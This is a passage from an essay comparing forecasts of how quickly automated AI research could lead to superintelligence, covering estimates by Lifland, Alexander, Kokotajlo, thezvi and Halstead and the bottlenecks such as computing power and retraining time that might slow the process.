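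One of his reasons for expecting a short gap is that in chess and Go, AI went from beating some professionals to beating everyone in only a few years. His reasons for expecting a longer one include scarce computing power, a lack of training data above the human level, and systems that are very good at some parts of a job and very bad at others. None of these is a mundane obstacle. He also calls self-improvement one of the biggest blank spots in his thinking, because nobody knows what happens when a company has far more talent than computing power.

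Alexander's odds for a century of technology in a year are closer to a forecast of the singularity, and they take into account something like a recurring delay. People usually need to work with one level of technology for a while before they discover how to reach the next. If each level took more than a year to spread, even a brilliant AI couldn't fit a hundred levels into one year. He doesn't treat this as decisive, since technology already advances far faster than it did in the ancient world.

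Lifland's estimate is based on the AI Futures Project's model. The period it covers starts before research is fully automated, so it includes some time when people still choose the experiments. The model alone gave a 26% chance of less than a year and a 43% chance of less than three. Lifland raised both, mainly because the model left out automated chip design and manufacturing, and because a company with abundant AI labour could favour research that needs less computing power. He thought unknown mistakes in the model were more likely to make the forecast too fast than too slow, but he gave more weight to the reasons for speed. In the simulations, the time from automated research to superintelligence ranges from a few months to much longer, and some intelligence explosions stall until the company gets more computing power.

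Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* also considers a timeline of months possible. It examines the two major obstacles, limited computing power and long training runs, which are both hard limits.

The newest AI Futures forecasts are about when this stretch will begin. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. In April, Kokotajlo (2026) had put his median date for automated coding, an earlier milestone, at mid-2028 and Lifland's at mid-2030. These forecasts can shift by a year or more within months, so a few weeks of delay from leftover obstacles would be hard to detect in them.

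In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi reads the same report more cautiously, putting the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Even if no one tried to slow down, he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028.

None of these forecasts includes a separate estimate for mundane delay. The closest is an adjustment Brendan Halstead made in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) to allow for unknown steps that have to happen one after another, since real AI research has many more stages than the model. Each simulation has a 25% chance of requiring at least six months to get from automated coding to AI that matches top human experts in virtually every cognitive task. This minimum would stretch a four-month path to six months but wouldn't change a two-year one. Halstead doesn't cite any records of real delays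 to support the 25% or the six months.

The August update also says its forecasts assume that progress is as fast as technically feasible, for example without a government intervening to slow it down. The forecasters hadn't been consistent about this before. An unsigned contract isn't a technical limit, so on a strict reading these forecasts exclude any delay it causes.

Until recently, the model also left out the time a company needs to retrain its AI systems with newly discovered methods. Adding it made very fast takeoffs less likely. The update gives this as an example of a serial bottleneck that its forecasters had missed, and says there may be others.
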